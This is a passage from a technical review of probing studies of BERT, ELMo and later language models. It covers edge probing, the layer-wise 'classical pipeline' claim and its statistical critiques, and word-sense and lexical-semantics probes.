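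A related problem is that a rule could solve some test items by memorizing the training labels. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, estimated the share of such items at 98 percent for part of speech, 45 percent for constituents and only 7 percent for SPR2. The part-of-speech figure is hard to reconcile with lexical baselines of about 90, since those can memorize words too.

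With these items removed, a linear probe on BERT's top layer scored 62.2 percent on constituents, compared with 38.2 percent for random weights. On SPR2, the F1 scores were 75.1 for BERT and 69.9 for random weights. The filtering exaggerates these gaps because it removes the items that a random network can solve. Still, the smaller gap on SPR2 agrees with the original pattern.

Encoders are harder to compare because their lexical baselines differ in strength. ELMo's average score is 6.3 points higher than CoVe's, but its lexical baseline is higher by about as much, so context adds almost the same amount to both, 9.1 and 9.0 points. ELMo's context-free layer can use a word's endings, unlike CoVe's GloVe vectors. GPT ties with ELMo on the final score but gains 11.4 points from context. These gains are better evidence of what the encoders add than the final scores, which show which vectors are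 more useful.

The baselines also affect the comparison between syntax and semantics. On SPR2, the baseline that uses only the words scores 82.1, perhaps because a verb like "endorsed" already implies that the person endorsing was aware of doing so. A small gain over this baseline could mean that the encoder misses the semantic information in the context, or that the task needs little of it. A skyline would help separate these explanations, but Tenney and colleagues give none. The probe also had only 4,900 training examples for SPR2, compared with 1.9 million for constituents.

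The BERT-large results weaken the conclusion further. The model makes 65 percent fewer errors than the lexical baseline on OntoNotes coreference and 58 percent fewer on constituents, so coreference no longer looks like the harder case. The evidence supports the narrower claim that context helped more with grammatical labels than with proto-roles in the encoders of 2018, but it doesn't establish that contextual vectors encode syntax better than semantics in general.

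### Later use of the suite

Later in 2019, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* reused the tasks to study which of BERT's layers represent each kind of label. In *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (2021), Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein applied four of the tasks to BERT models fine-tuned to answer questions. Coreference scored 81.2 both before and after fine-tuning on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. A model trained on random answers scored only 7.4 at question answering, compared with 81.9 after normal training, but its coreference score was still 78.9. Probe scores are evidently a poor guide to how well a model performs its task. The researchers suspected biases in the probing data.

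The suite also became a benchmark for new encoders. Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023), in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, averaged five of the tasks to evaluate models about the size of BERT-base, trained on a corpus one thirtieth as large as BERT's. Their models scored about 95.3, compared with 93.8 for BERT and 73.1 for random weights. Changing how words were masked in training barely changed this average, although it moved accuracy on a test of grammatical minimal pairs from 80.1 to 84.2 percent. With scores this high, the five tasks can no longer distinguish well between good encoders.

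Researchers still use the edge probing format. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) adopts it but replaces attention pooling with the vector of each span's first token. FlashHolmes, a benchmark used in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), has nearly 200 probing datasets, including ones for constituents, semantic roles and coreference. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) repeats the original conclusion without the qualification that BERT-large's coreference results make necessary.

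## Layer-by-layer evidence and the claim that BERT repeats the classical pipeline

Many language systems built before neural networks were pipelines, in which each program used the output of the previous one. A tagger labeled parts of speech, a parser found the grammatical structure, and other programs recognized names, assigned semantic roles and resolved coreference. Research published in 2019 concluded that BERT represents these steps in the same order, from its lower layers to its upper ones. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this the pipeline hypothesis and describes it as an early and influential argument from probing. Earlier results were consistent with it. Belinkov and colleagues had found that lower layers of translation encoders tended to do better on parts of speech and higher layers on semantic tags, and Blevins and colleagues that the labels of larger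 phrases were often easier to extract from deeper layers.

### Layers of bidirectional language models

*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such a pattern depends on the architecture. It compared four bidirectional language models trained on the same text of about a billion words. Each combined a left-to-right and a right-to-left network, as ELMo does. The models were a two-layer LSTM, a four-layer LSTM, a six-layer Transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network.

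A linear probe for part of speech reached 97.2 to 97.4 percent accuracy. It did best on the first layer of the LSTM, the second of the Transformer and the third of the convolutional network. To test phrase structure, Peters and colleagues trained a linear classifier to label every possible span of a sentence, then combined its predictions into a valid tree. The best layers gave an F1 of nearly 80, compared with 18.1 for static GloVe vectors. In every network, the best layer for phrase structure was either the same as the best layer for part of speech or higher in the network.

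The coreference test did not use a trained probe. It used 904 sentences that contain a pronoun and the noun phrase it refers to. Peters and colleagues took the pronoun's vector and subtracted the average vector of the smallest phrase around it, to remove information about local grammar. They then chose the preceding noun with the same grammatical number whose vector was most similar to the result. Accuracy peaked at 52 to 57 percent, near the top of each network. A rule that picks the first noun with the right number got 47 percent, and a trained coreference system got 64 percent.

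Peters and colleagues explained this order by the amount of context each task needs. A phrase label depends on more of the sentence than a part-of-speech tag, and a pronoun can refer to something even further away. They also found that the middle layers were the most useful to other systems, because the top layers specialize in predicting words. Liu and colleagues later saw this specialization in LSTMs but not in Transformers.

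### The ten sentence tasks on BERT

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran the ten sentence tasks of Conneau and colleagues on each of the 12 layers of BERT-base. They represented each sentence by the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of its input. The table gives percent accuracies, with the best layer in parentheses. The last column gives the layer where BERT's margin over an untrained BERT was largest.

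| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 | Largest margin over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (3) | 69.5 | 3 |
| Word content | Surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (4) | 49.1 | 4 |
| Tree depth | Syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (6) | 34.7 | 6 |
| Top constituents | Syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (7) | 76.5 | 9 and 10 |
| Bigram shift | Syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (9) | 86.4 | 9 |
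| Tense | Semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (9) | 89.5 | 9 |
| Subject number | Semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (6) | 84.0 | 9 |
| Object number | Semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (7) | 78.7 | 1 |
| Semantic odd man out | Semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (12) | 65.2 | 12 |
| Coordination inversion | Semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (9) | 74.9 | 9 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT represents surface features in its lower layers, syntax in the middle ones and meaning in the upper ones. Results on the two surface tasks fit this pattern well. By layer 12, accuracy on sentence length is 21.4 points lower than in an untrained BERT. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training replaces this simple information with more complex features.

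The boundary between syntax and semantics is much less clear. Only odd man out peaks at the top, and subject number peaks at as low a layer as tree depth. When scores are measured as gains over the untrained network, five of the eight syntactic and semantic tasks peak at layer 9, with top constituents tied between layers 9 and 10. The result for object number is probably due to the uneven baseline, since the untrained network scored only 50.4 percent at layer 1 but 63.5 percent at layer 2.

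The best layer for a property also depends on which vectors the researcher tests. Jawahar and colleagues built a vector for each of 3,000 phrases from its first and last words, then grouped the vectors by similarity to see whether the groups matched the phrase types. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.38 at layer 1 and below 0.2 from layer 7 upward. Phrase type is a syntactic property, yet by this measure it is clearest at the bottom of the network.

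In another experiment, they masked a verb and trained a probe to predict its number from BERT's vector at that position. With no attractors between subject and verb, accuracy was already 90.9 percent at layer 1 and reached 95.7 percent at layer 8. With four attractors, layer 1 fell to 20 percent, far below chance, so its vectors apparently reflected the number of the intervening nouns. Layer 9 did best on these sentences, at 48.9 percent. The probe predicts the same property in both cases, but the subject is on average 1.5 words from the verb in sentences with no attractors and 13.3 words away in those with four. Distance alone can therefore change how much the deeper layers help.

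### The center of gravity and the expected layer

Tenney, Das and Pavlick stated the pipeline hypothesis most strongly in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They applied eight span tasks from edge probing to the 24 layers of BERT-large and summarized the results with two statistics.

The first takes the scalar-mixing weights s⁽ˡ⁾ that the probe learns for a task and gives the average layer, counting the context-free vectors as layer 0:

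center of gravity = Σ l · s⁽ˡ⁾, summed over l = 0, …, L

If the probe gave all 25 sets of vectors in BERT-large the same weight, the center of gravity would be 12.

The second statistic measures how many layers a probe needs. A probe on a single layer can miss information that is spread over several layers, or that an upper layer has discarded. Tenney, Das and Pavlick therefore trained a series of cumulative probes. The probe P⁽ˡ⁾ receives a learned mixture of layer l and all the layers below it. The differential score is the gain in F1 from adding one more layer:

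Δ⁽ˡ⁾ = Score(P⁽ˡ⁾) − Score(P⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ l · Δ⁽ˡ⁾ / Σ Δ⁽ˡ⁾, with both sums over l = 1, …, L

The sums leave out layer 0, so examples that the probe can label without context don't count. Examples that it still gets wrong with all the layers don't count either.

Suppose a network has four layers, and adding each layer in turn raises the score on one task by 6, 2, 0 and 2 points. The expected layer is (1·6 + 2·2 + 3·0 + 4·2)/10 = 1.8. If the gains on a second task are 6, 0, 0 and 4, its expected layer is (1·6 + 4·4)/10 = 2.2. Both tasks gain most at layer 1, and the second has a higher expected layer only because all of its remaining gain comes at layer 4.

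On BERT-large, Tenney, Das and Pavlick found the same order with both statistics: part of speech first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT-base gave the same general order. However, the two statistics differ on where the information is. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow regularities.

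Named-entity labeling fits the order less well. The paper's abstract places it between parsing and semantic roles, but its expected layer is low because the probe labeled many names correctly after one layer. The probes for relations and proto-roles used all the layers about equally, so these two tasks have no clear location.

### Toronto, the city and the team

An order that holds on average may not hold for every sentence. Tenney, Das and Pavlick also tracked how the cumulative probes' predictions for single sentences changed across the layers of BERT-base. One sentence began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat" and "toronto" is a baseball team. The first probes labeled "toronto" as a place. According to the conference poster for *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, the probes had identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked by the time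 they reached layer 2 or 3, and the label changed from place to organization between layers 3 and 7. The semantic role was therefore decodable before the correct type of name, the reverse of the claimed order.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick take this as evidence that BERT can use higher-level information to revise a lower-level decision. But the probes don't show why the label changed. Each layer has its own probe, so the new label could reflect information that arrived independently of the semantic role. Testing their interpretation would require changing the role information inside BERT and checking whether the type of name changes too. They also selected sentences with ambiguous labels, so the examples can't show how often such reversals occur.

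### Testing the order statistically

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, objected that researchers had judged the order by looking at tables and graphs, and tested both sets of results statistically. For the ten sentence tasks, they ranked the surface tasks 1, the syntactic tasks 2 and the semantic tasks 3, and compared these ranks with each task's best layer. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is positive if more pairs of tasks follow the predicted order than reverse it, and 1 if the orders agree perfectly.

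τ was 0.596 for all ten tasks but fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. As the table above shows, both surface tasks peak at lower layers than all the others, so every pair of a surface and a non-surface task follows the pipeline. Among the 15 pairs of a syntactic and a semantic task, the semantic task peaks at a higher layer in eight, a lower layer in three and the same layer in four.

The result of this test depends on how the researcher classifies the tasks. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that tense, subject number and object number are arguably matters of grammar, and Niu and colleagues agreed. If those three tasks count as syntactic, τ without the surface tasks rises to about 0.60, and no semantic task peaks below a syntactic one. But this classification leaves only two semantic tasks, too few to establish a general order.

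For the eight span tasks, Niu and colleagues found that the pipeline order correlated strongly with the expected layer (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005) but only weakly with the center of gravity (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). The weak correlation could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't rule out a real order, because with only eight tasks a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The eight tasks also include relations and proto-roles, which are not among the five tasks that Tenney, Das and Pavlick list in order. The mixing weights for these two tasks are nearly equal across layers, which puts their centers of gravity close to 12 wherever the tasks belong in the pipeline.

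### Spread-out gains and ordinal layers

The strong correlation with the expected layer is also problematic, because this statistic combines how late the gains come with how widely they are spread. Niu and colleagues observed that all eight tasks have their largest gain in the first four layers, and six of them in the first layer. Spreading the remaining gains over more layers therefore raises the expected layer. A task with equal gains at all 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5, even though no layer mattered more than another.

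The more semantic tasks did have more evenly spread gains. Pipeline order had a correlation of −0.869 with how far the gains were from an even spread. Niu and colleagues conclude that the results are equally consistent with BERT processing surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel throughout its layers, with the semantic information more spread out.

They also argue that averaging layer numbers is a statistical fallacy because the numbers are ordinal, meaning that they give the order of the layers but don't guarantee that each step adds the same amount of processing. In another invented example, one task makes its entire gain at layer 2, and another makes half its gain at layer 1 and half at layer 4, so their expected layers are 2 and 2.5. If the step from layer 1 to layer 2 does as much processing as three ordinary steps, the four layers belong at positions 1, 4, 5 and 6. The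 averages become 4 and 3.5, which reverses the order of the tasks.

Some comparisons hold however the layers are spaced. In the earlier example, where the gains were 6, 2, 0, 2 and 6, 0, 0, 4, the second task always comes later because the only difference is that two points of gain come at layer 4 instead of layer 2. An expected layer is also a legitimate average if it just means a position in the stack. The objection applies when researchers treat it as a measure of how much processing a task needs.

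Another problem is that adding a layer sometimes lowered the score, even though it gave the probe more information. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attributed this to overfitting. As Niu and colleagues point out, the differential scores then measure both how well the probe generalizes and what BERT's layers contain.

### What GridLoc found across tokens and seeds

Scalar mixing learns one set of layer weights for a whole task, so it can't show whether the useful layer varies between sentences. Niu and colleagues built a probe, GridLoc, that computes new weights for each sentence. At every layer, a small recurrent network processes the token vectors and assigns each token a weight. The probe uses these weights to combine the tokens within each layer, then combines the layers using a second set of weights and passes the result to a classifier.

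They applied GridLoc to the ten sentence tasks with 20 random seeds, which set the probe's starting weights, and recorded the results after each of 30 passes through the training data. Over all these runs, τ was 0.503 for the full pipeline and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The layer with the most weight also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation that ranged from 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense. For bigram shift, the standard deviation was 2.16 with one seed and 0.78 with another.

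The tokens that received the most weight were much more consistent. For tense, the probe gave the most weight to the verb or its ending, and for coordination inversion to the conjunction. In most tasks, the same token received the most weight at every layer. Tree depth was the exception, with prepositions receiving their highest weight at layer 3.2 on average and nouns at layer 7.3. Prepositions and nouns differ only in part of speech, so they belong to the same level of the pipeline, yet the probe used them at different depths.

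GridLoc has limitations too, because researchers disagree about whether attention weights reveal what a network relies on. The recurrent network can also carry information from one token to the next, so a high weight on the verb doesn't prove that the information was in the verb's own vector. The finding that results vary between seeds is more secure, and it means the best layer from a single training run can be misleading.

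### Dutch and multilingual BERT

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, had already found a similar variety within a single task. They probed BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and mBERT, a BERT trained on 104 languages, using Dutch data for part of speech, dependencies, names and coreference. Both models roughly followed the pipeline order. The mixing weights peaked between layers 5 and 9, always earlier in mBERT than in BERTje. The results for part of speech and dependencies were similar on Wikipedia and on news text, so the type of text doesn't explain them.

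De Vries and colleagues then trained a separate part-of-speech probe on each set of vectors, 13 for each model. All 26 probes labeled the same 85 percent of the test words correctly, so they concentrated on the remaining 1,720. Accuracy on most small grammatical classes, such as pronouns, rose until about the sixth layer and then stayed level. Nouns were easy to identify in the early layers, accuracy on verbs kept rising for longer, and adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

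The predicted label for an individual word could also switch back and forth between layers. In one sentence where the Dutch word *maar* ("but") is a conjunction, the BERTje probes labeled it an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10 and a conjunction at the others. Reporting only one peak layer for part-of-speech tagging hides these differences. De Vries and colleagues recommend combining several layers instead of choosing the best one.

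### Context length as a hidden cause

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the expected-layer results but questioned what causes the order. Semantic tasks often involve words that are far apart, so their later position might reflect distance rather than meaning. They defined an example's context length as the distance from the start of its first span to the end of its last, and calculated the expected layer separately for different lengths. They used BERT-base and seven of the span tasks, leaving out part of speech.

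For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose when they included longer examples. Differences in length can also reverse the order of two tasks. At every range of lengths they tested, the expected layer was lower for dependencies than for names. But if all the dependency examples spanned nine or more tokens and all the names spanned three to five, the expected layer would be higher for dependencies.

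For example, suppose the expected layer for dependencies is 2 in short examples and 5 in long ones, and for names it is 3 in short examples and 6 in long ones. Dependencies come one layer earlier at either length. But if 80 percent of the dependency examples are long and only 20 percent of the name examples are, the averages are 0.2·2 + 0.8·5 = 4.4 for dependencies and 0.8·3 + 0.2·6 = 3.6 for names, so dependencies appear to come later.

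To remove this effect, Slobodkin and colleagues gave both tasks the same distribution of lengths. The difference that remains is called the natural direct effect. For tasks t₁ and t₂, with the lengths of t₁ imposed on both, it is

NDE = Σ [E(l | c, t₂) − E(l | c, t₁)] · P(c | t₁), summed over the context lengths c

where E(l | c, t) is the expected layer for examples of task t with length c, and P(c | t₁) is the share of t₁'s examples with that length. In the invented case this gives 0.2·(3 − 2) + 0.8·(6 − 5) = 1, the correct difference of one layer. In the real data, the adjustment made one difference between tasks more than 50 times larger and reduced another by 86 percent.

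Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks by choosing context lengths for each task separately, though some of the 196 require quite artificial datasets. Context length therefore makes the order unstable but can't produce every order. Some differences between tasks remain whatever the lengths are, and other causes, such as the difficulty of the examples, could contribute to them.

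### Layer-wise studies of large decoder models

Much larger decoder models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have since replaced BERT. Researchers disagree about how far the pipeline hypothesis applies to these models. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes the hypothesis as an emerging consensus for large language models and reports partial confirmation from a study of the models' vectors. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) says that this line of work rarely went beyond BERT and has largely been abandoned because its methods could not disentangle their results.

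*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) went well beyond BERT, probing 25 models, from BERT-base to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in six languages. One probe predicted a word's lexeme, such as "walk" for "walked", and another its inflection, such as past tense. In English, a linear probe predicted inflection with about 90 to 100 percent accuracy at every layer. Accuracy on lexemes started at 80 to 100 percent and fell with depth, most sharply in BERT and similar encoders. In Turkish, lexeme accuracy fell from 95 to 25 percent.

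Li and Subramani also trained probes on random labels, assigning one to each word form as Hewitt and Liang did. For inflection, accuracy was 40 to 60 points higher on the real labels than on the random ones. For lexemes there was almost no difference, so the high lexeme accuracy in the early layers mostly shows that the vectors identify the word form. This fits the finding that surface information is strongest in the lowest layers, but inflection is not tied to a particular stage. Li and Subramani caution that there are many more lexemes than inflections to choose from, which may explain part of the contrast.

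In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested each layer's vectors on 32 tasks that involved classifying, grouping and ranking texts. Their models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which is not a Transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, with average improvements of 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers gives the intermediate ones an advantage, but the average scores across tasks also peaked in the middle. Peters and colleagues had found the same in much smaller networks.

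Skean and colleagues also measured how much each layer compresses its vectors, using the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Here Z is a matrix whose rows are the layer's vectors, and pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of ZZᵀ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Entropy is low when the vectors vary mainly in a few directions. It dropped sharply in the middle layers of models that predict the next token but changed less in BERT, and they concluded that the training objective is the main cause of this difference.

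Li and Subramani used a related measure and found a sharp mid-layer collapse in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but a gradual decline in Gemma, Llama and OLMo 2. All of these models predict the next token, so the training objective alone can't explain the difference. The collapse coincided with unusually large values in a few dimensions. Probe accuracy stayed high even where the vectors were compressed, so compression doesn't mean that linguistic information disappears.

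### The version of the claim that survives

The evidence supports a gradual change in what the layers encode. Sentence length and word identity are easiest to decode from the lower layers, and properties that depend on distant words tend to need more layers than those that depend on nearby ones. The middle layers are usually the most useful for other tasks. On average, syntax appears in earlier layers than semantics, but that order depends on how researchers classify the tasks, which statistic they use and how long their examples are.

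The stronger claim, that BERT has separate stages that work like the programs in a classical pipeline, lacks support. In a real pipeline, the parser needs the tagger's output. Layer-wise probes show at which layer a property becomes decodable, but they don't show whether later layers use it to compute the next property.

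## Probing for word sense and lexical meaning

A word's vector could encode its part of speech, number and grammatical role without encoding what the word means. "Bank", for example, is a singular noun whether it means a lender or the slope beside a river. Researchers therefore tested whether a word's contextual vectors separate its senses. They also tested whether the vectors of different words encode relations between meanings, such as similarity and hypernymy (the relation between a broader term and a narrower one, such as "bird" and "robin").

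The senses in these experiments usually come from WordNet, a database of English with more than 200,000 word-sense pairs. Many of the labeled examples come from SemCor, a corpus that annotators marked with WordNet senses.

### Nearest-neighbor disambiguation

Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing the right sense for a word in context. The simplest probe for it has no weights to train. For "bank", the researcher runs sentences labeled by sense through the frozen encoder and collects the vector of "bank" from each one. Averaging the vectors for each sense, financial or riverside, gives that sense's centroid. The probe then assigns a new occurrence of "bank" the sense whose centroid is closest to its vector.

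Suppose the vectors have two dimensions. The financial examples are (4, 1), (5, 0) and (3, 2), with centroid (4, 1). The riverside examples are (1, 4), (0, 3) and (2, 5), with centroid (1, 4). A new occurrence at (2, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.74 to the financial centroid and 0.94 to the riverside centroid, so the probe labels it as a riverside bank. A variant skips the averaging and copies the label of the closest example, which lets the researcher read the sentence that determined each label.

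The usual baseline gives every word its most frequent sense, so it also serves as the lexical baseline. It is hard to beat because most words have one dominant sense. If 80 percent of the uses of "bank" are financial, a probe that is equally accurate on both senses has to be more than 80 percent accurate on each to beat the baseline. Rare senses also have few labeled examples, so their centroids are unreliable, and a probe can't predict a sense that has no examples.

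### Scores for ELMo and BERT

The ELMo paper, *Deep contextualized word representations*, concluded from this kind of test that the upper LSTM layer captures word sense and the lower one captures syntax. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, repeated the procedure with BERT-base. They computed centroids for 33,362 senses from SemCor and tested them on a standard suite covering 3,669 senses. BERT's final layer had an F1 of 71.1, compared with 70.1 for ELMo and 64.8 for a baseline that always chose the most frequent sense. Accuracy rose with every layer. BERT's score was a record for the task, but it made only 18 percent fewer errors than the baseline.

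Coenen and colleagues then trained a matrix to move vectors of the same sense closer together and vectors of different senses further apart. The transformed vectors scored 71.2 percent with 128 dimensions instead of 768, and the researchers suggested that sense information lies in a small subspace. But a random matrix of the same size scored 69.6, so most of the result doesn't depend on finding a special subspace. The trained matrix has a clearer advantage at 16 dimensions, where it scored 65.3 and the random one 61.0, though 65.3 is barely above the baseline.

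Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, used the closest-example variant to compare BERT-large, ELMo and Flair, which builds its vectors from language models that read one character at a time. For BERT, they joined the vectors of the last four layers. The table gives F1 scores using the single closest example and, for each SemEval test, lists the training corpus that worked better for BERT.

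| Test set | Examples per sense | Most frequent sense | Flair | ELMo | BERT | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SensEval-2 | 11.2 | 54.8 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 76.1 | 66.9 |
| SensEval-3 | 32.6 | 59.0 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 78.6 | 73.4 |
| SemEval 2007, coarse senses | 5.4 | 70.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 81.1 | 90.6 |
| SemEval 2007, fine senses | 6.8 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 52.6 | 59.8 | 71.4 |

BERT almost halves the baseline's errors on the two SensEval tests, which come with their own training sentences. It compares much less well with earlier systems on the SemEval tests, where the labeled examples are fewer and come from different kinds of text. The best earlier system on those tests was a trained network that also took BERT vectors as input, so the low nearest-neighbor scores don't show that the vectors lack information about sense. The nearest-neighbor distance depends on all the vectors' dimensions,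 including those unrelated to sense.

Some errors arose because the method at first allowed a verb such as "to balloon" to match the noun "balloon". When Wiedemann and colleagues restricted matches to the same part of speech, the coarse SemEval score rose from 81.1 to 85.2. Other errors were between senses that people also find hard to tell apart, such as WordNet's "look attentively" and "follow with the eyes or the mind" for the verb "watch". *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) cites earlier criticism that WordNet's senses are too fine-grained and probes for broader semantic classes instead.

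### What separable clusters show

Wiedemann and colleagues also plotted the vectors of "bank" in two dimensions. The word's senses were scattered in Flair and slightly separated in ELMo, while several formed distinct clusters in BERT. They concluded that BERT encodes some form of sense knowledge. Coenen and colleagues found equally clear clusters for "die" in 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, but within one cluster the vectors were also arranged by how many people died. Dictionaries don't treat that as a difference in sense, so a vector's position evidently also depends on other features of the sentence.

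Those features can outweigh a word's sense. In one SensEval-3 test sentence, guns stand along a river bank. The closest training example described a marine taking cover behind a grass bank, which WordNet classifies as a long ridge instead of sloping land. Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the match to the military setting of both sentences. In ordinary text, topic and sense usually change together, since banks that lend money appear in sentences about money. A probe that detected only the topic would therefore classify many occurrences correctly. A stricter test would keep the topic constant and vary the sense.

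Coenen and colleagues came closer to such a test by changing the context directly. They took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". For each word, they divided its similarity to the centroid of its own sense by its similarity to the centroid of the other sense. In the final layer, the average ratio fell from 1.43 to 1.28 after joining, and the share of words closer to the wrong centroid rose from 2.4 to 8.2 percent. These error rates are low partly because each comparison involved only two senses. The centroids also averaged all occurrences of a sense, apparently including the one being tested.

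They interpret the shift as a sign that words absorb meaning indiscriminately from all the surrounding text. Their control complicates this interpretation, because joining a random sentence did not change the ratio. A random sentence might still move the vector, but no more toward one sense than the other.

Plots of words chosen for their ambiguity make clusters of contextual vectors look more useful than they are. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested methods that group a word's occurrences by sense without labeled examples. Earlier test sets contained mostly ambiguous words, so they built one from SemCor with the natural proportion of words that have a single sense. On their main measure, no unsupervised method, whether it clustered contextual vectors or prompted GPT-4o or Llama models, did better than putting all occurrences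 of a word into one cluster. Clusters of vectors may match senses for some words, but without labels they are a poor guide to which words have more than one sense.

### What a vector reveals about its neighbors

Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, measured how much one word's vector reveals about the other words in its sentence. They generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and trained a separate probe for each position. For example, a probe might predict from the vector of "questioned" whether the subject is animate. The other properties were the number and gender of each noun, the tense of the verb, whether the verb describes a change or a state, and whether it can also be used without an object, as "melted" is in "the ice melted". Each task had 4,000 training and 1,000 test sentences. Probes on static GloVe vectors scored at chance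 except on the word that carried the property, so the other words did not predict the property by themselves.

Probes could decode the subject's number and animacy with high accuracy from every position in BERT's final layer and ELMo's upper layer, often almost perfectly. Gender was more local in BERT. A probe could decode it almost perfectly from the subject's own vector but with only about 75 percent accuracy from the other words' vectors. GPT reads left to right, so its vectors contained nothing about the subject before the subject appeared. From the word after the subject onward, probes could decode the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly. GPT's vector for the object contained more information about the subject than about the object itself.

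The pattern mostly held when Klafka and Ettinger lengthened the sentences with relative clauses and adjectives, so it doesn't depend on the words being adjacent. They also trained probes to identify which of 30 nouns was the subject. Accuracy was well above chance but far from perfect, and they concluded that the vectors carry general features of neighboring words more reliably than the words' identities. However, each task used only 100 target words, and they don't mention keeping the training and test words apart. Some of the success on animacy or gender could come from partly recognizing nouns seen in training.

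These results may explain the mistake with the grass bank. If the vector for "bank" carries features of the surrounding words, two occurrences can have similar vectors because the words around them are similar, even if their senses differ.

### Building one vector per word

In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) studied what a word's vectors have in common across contexts, rather than the differences that disambiguation depends on. They built one fixed vector per word from BERT models for English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish, and compared these with fastText's static vectors, which use parts of words as well as whole words.

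They varied the model's training languages, the number of sentences used per word, the handling of special tokens, and the layer. BERT models trained on a single language worked much better than multilingual BERT. Averaging a word's vectors over ten sentences worked better than giving BERT the word on its own, but using 100 sentences added little. Leaving out the special tokens that BERT adds to its input helped consistently. The table gives results for single layers of the single-language models, using 100 sentences per word. The measures differ between tasks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

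| Task | Languages | Layer 0 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human similarity ratings | English | .503 | .513 (1) | .390 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings | Finnish | .445 | .466 (1) | .286 |
| Completing analogies | English | .220 | .293 (2 and 4) | .229 |
| Finding a word's translation | English–German | .310 | .400 (3) | .287 |
| Finding a word's translation | German–Finnish | .211 | .303 (5) | .236 |
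| Retrieving documents in another language | English–German | .059 | .060 (1 and 3) | .038 |

All the best layers are between 1 and 5, whereas sense disambiguation in BERT-base improved up to the last layer. These findings are compatible because upper layers adapt a word's vector more closely to its sentence, as Ethayarajh found in 2019. This adaptation helps separate the word's senses but obscures what its occurrences share.

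Averaging several lower layers worked better than any single one, though the best English similarity score rose only to .518. The best number of layers depended on the task, as adding layers above the fourth slowly lowered the English similarity score but kept improving analogy scores.

The best BERT-based vectors outperformed fastText on analogies, on similarity in three of four languages, and on predicting relations such as synonymy and hypernymy. FastText was better overall on the two tasks that involve a second language. Because a neural network predicted the relations, those scores should be compared with its score on random vectors, which was .473 in English. Guessing among five equally common classes would score about .2, so the network could evidently learn a good deal about the particular words in its training pairs.

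### Hypernymy

BERT can also answer questions about categories without a trained probe. Given "A robin is a ___", it should assign a high probability to "bird". In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT also answers correctly when the question is plural, as in "Robins are ___". They expanded a set of 18 such questions to 576 and had each method choose among nine categories, including birds, vehicles and trees. A word2vec baseline picked the category with the most similar vector. Another baseline gave BERT only the noun and the blank, without "is a" or "are". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

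| Method | Singular | Plural | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common category | 22.9 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| BERT, noun and blank only | 30.6 | 39.8 | 20.7 |
| word2vec | 60.6 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| BERT | 67.5 | 44.1 | 36.6 |

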